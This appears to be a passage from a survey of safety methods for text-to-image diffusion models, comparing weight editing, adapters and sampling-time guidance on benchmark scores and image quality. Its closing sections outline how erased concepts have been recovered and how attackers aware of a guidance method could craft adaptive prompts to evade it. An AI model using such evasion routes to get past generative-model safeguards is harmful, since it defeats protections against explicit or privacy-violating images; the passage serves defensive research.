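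A small trained adapter is a compromise between the two approaches. *SteerDiff* (Zhang, He and Chen, 2024) trains a classifier to find unsafe phrases in a prompt and a matrix to move their embeddings towards safe counterparts, such as from "killed" to "saved". To cover new terms, the operator retrains only this matrix on additional pairs of phrases. But the same matrix handles every kind of harm, so the operator can't use it to suppress violence while allowing nudity.

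### Damage to other images

Changing the weights affects every image, including those for harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues tested this with GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects, colours and positions. RECE lowered the overall score from 42.08% to 38.36%, and accuracy on prompts for two objects from 39.65% to 27.02%. SafeDiffusion-R1 raised the overall score to 47.83%, but its training included over 7,000 prompts similar to GenEval's. When trained on nudity prompts alone, it scored 44.12%. SafeDiffusion-R1 also raised FID on ordinary captions from 37.35 to 52.28, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to training on generated images. ESD scored 40.73 and UCE 37.41.

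Guidance whose weight depends on the image can leave the image alone when there is no sign of the unwanted concept. On PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 varied prompts, Concept Removal Guidance stayed closer to the unmodified model's images, with an FID of 25.08, compared with 40.93 for a fixed negative prompt and 49.40 for Dynamic Negative Guidance. MACE gives strong protection on MMA-Diffusion but clearly reduces image quality. In the main nudity comparison, it changed harmless images most and had the lowest CLIP score in the table above, 29.15 compared with 31.10 for the unmodified model.

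### Large unsafe sets, stored files and released weights

Guidance is suited to excluding a small part of what a model can produce. Yusuf and colleagues recommend retraining when there is about as much unsafe material as safe data, because the correction would then have to remove much of the model's distribution. The attempt to stop a face model from generating women was such a case, and it mostly failed. An attack prompt creates the same difficulty even if unsafe outputs are rare overall, because most of the outputs for that prompt can be unsafe.

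Methods that use reference files during sampling also require the operator to keep those files for as long as the protection lasts. These could be explicit pictures, for blocking nudity, or photographs of a person who has asked to be forgotten, for protecting privacy. Storing only the compressed latents doesn't solve this, because the model's decoder can turn them back into pictures. ESD and UCE need only text, and with a method that trains on the files, the operator could delete them afterwards.

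The case for changing the weights is strongest when a developer publishes the model. Gandikota and colleagues developed ESD, which builds the change into the weights, partly because users can easily get around restrictions that apply only during or after sampling. A company that keeps its weights private and controls the sampler doesn't face this problem, and can also combine the two approaches.

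Changing a model's weights doesn't always permanently remove a concept, since *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Models* recovered concepts that five different methods had supposedly erased.

### Attackers who know about the guidance

Those five methods included Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts, so simple forms of guidance have already failed against attacks that targeted them. The newer forms have faced easier tests, because Kim and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, and Yoon and colleagues all used fixed collections of attack prompts that other researchers had built against earlier models and defences. An attacker who knew about the Safe Denoiser could look for unsafe images that resemble none of the references, and one who knew about Concept Removal Guidance could look for prompts that keep its score below the threshold. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that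 their method may remain vulnerable to such adaptive prompts. The attack success rates in these tables are therefore better read as lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve.
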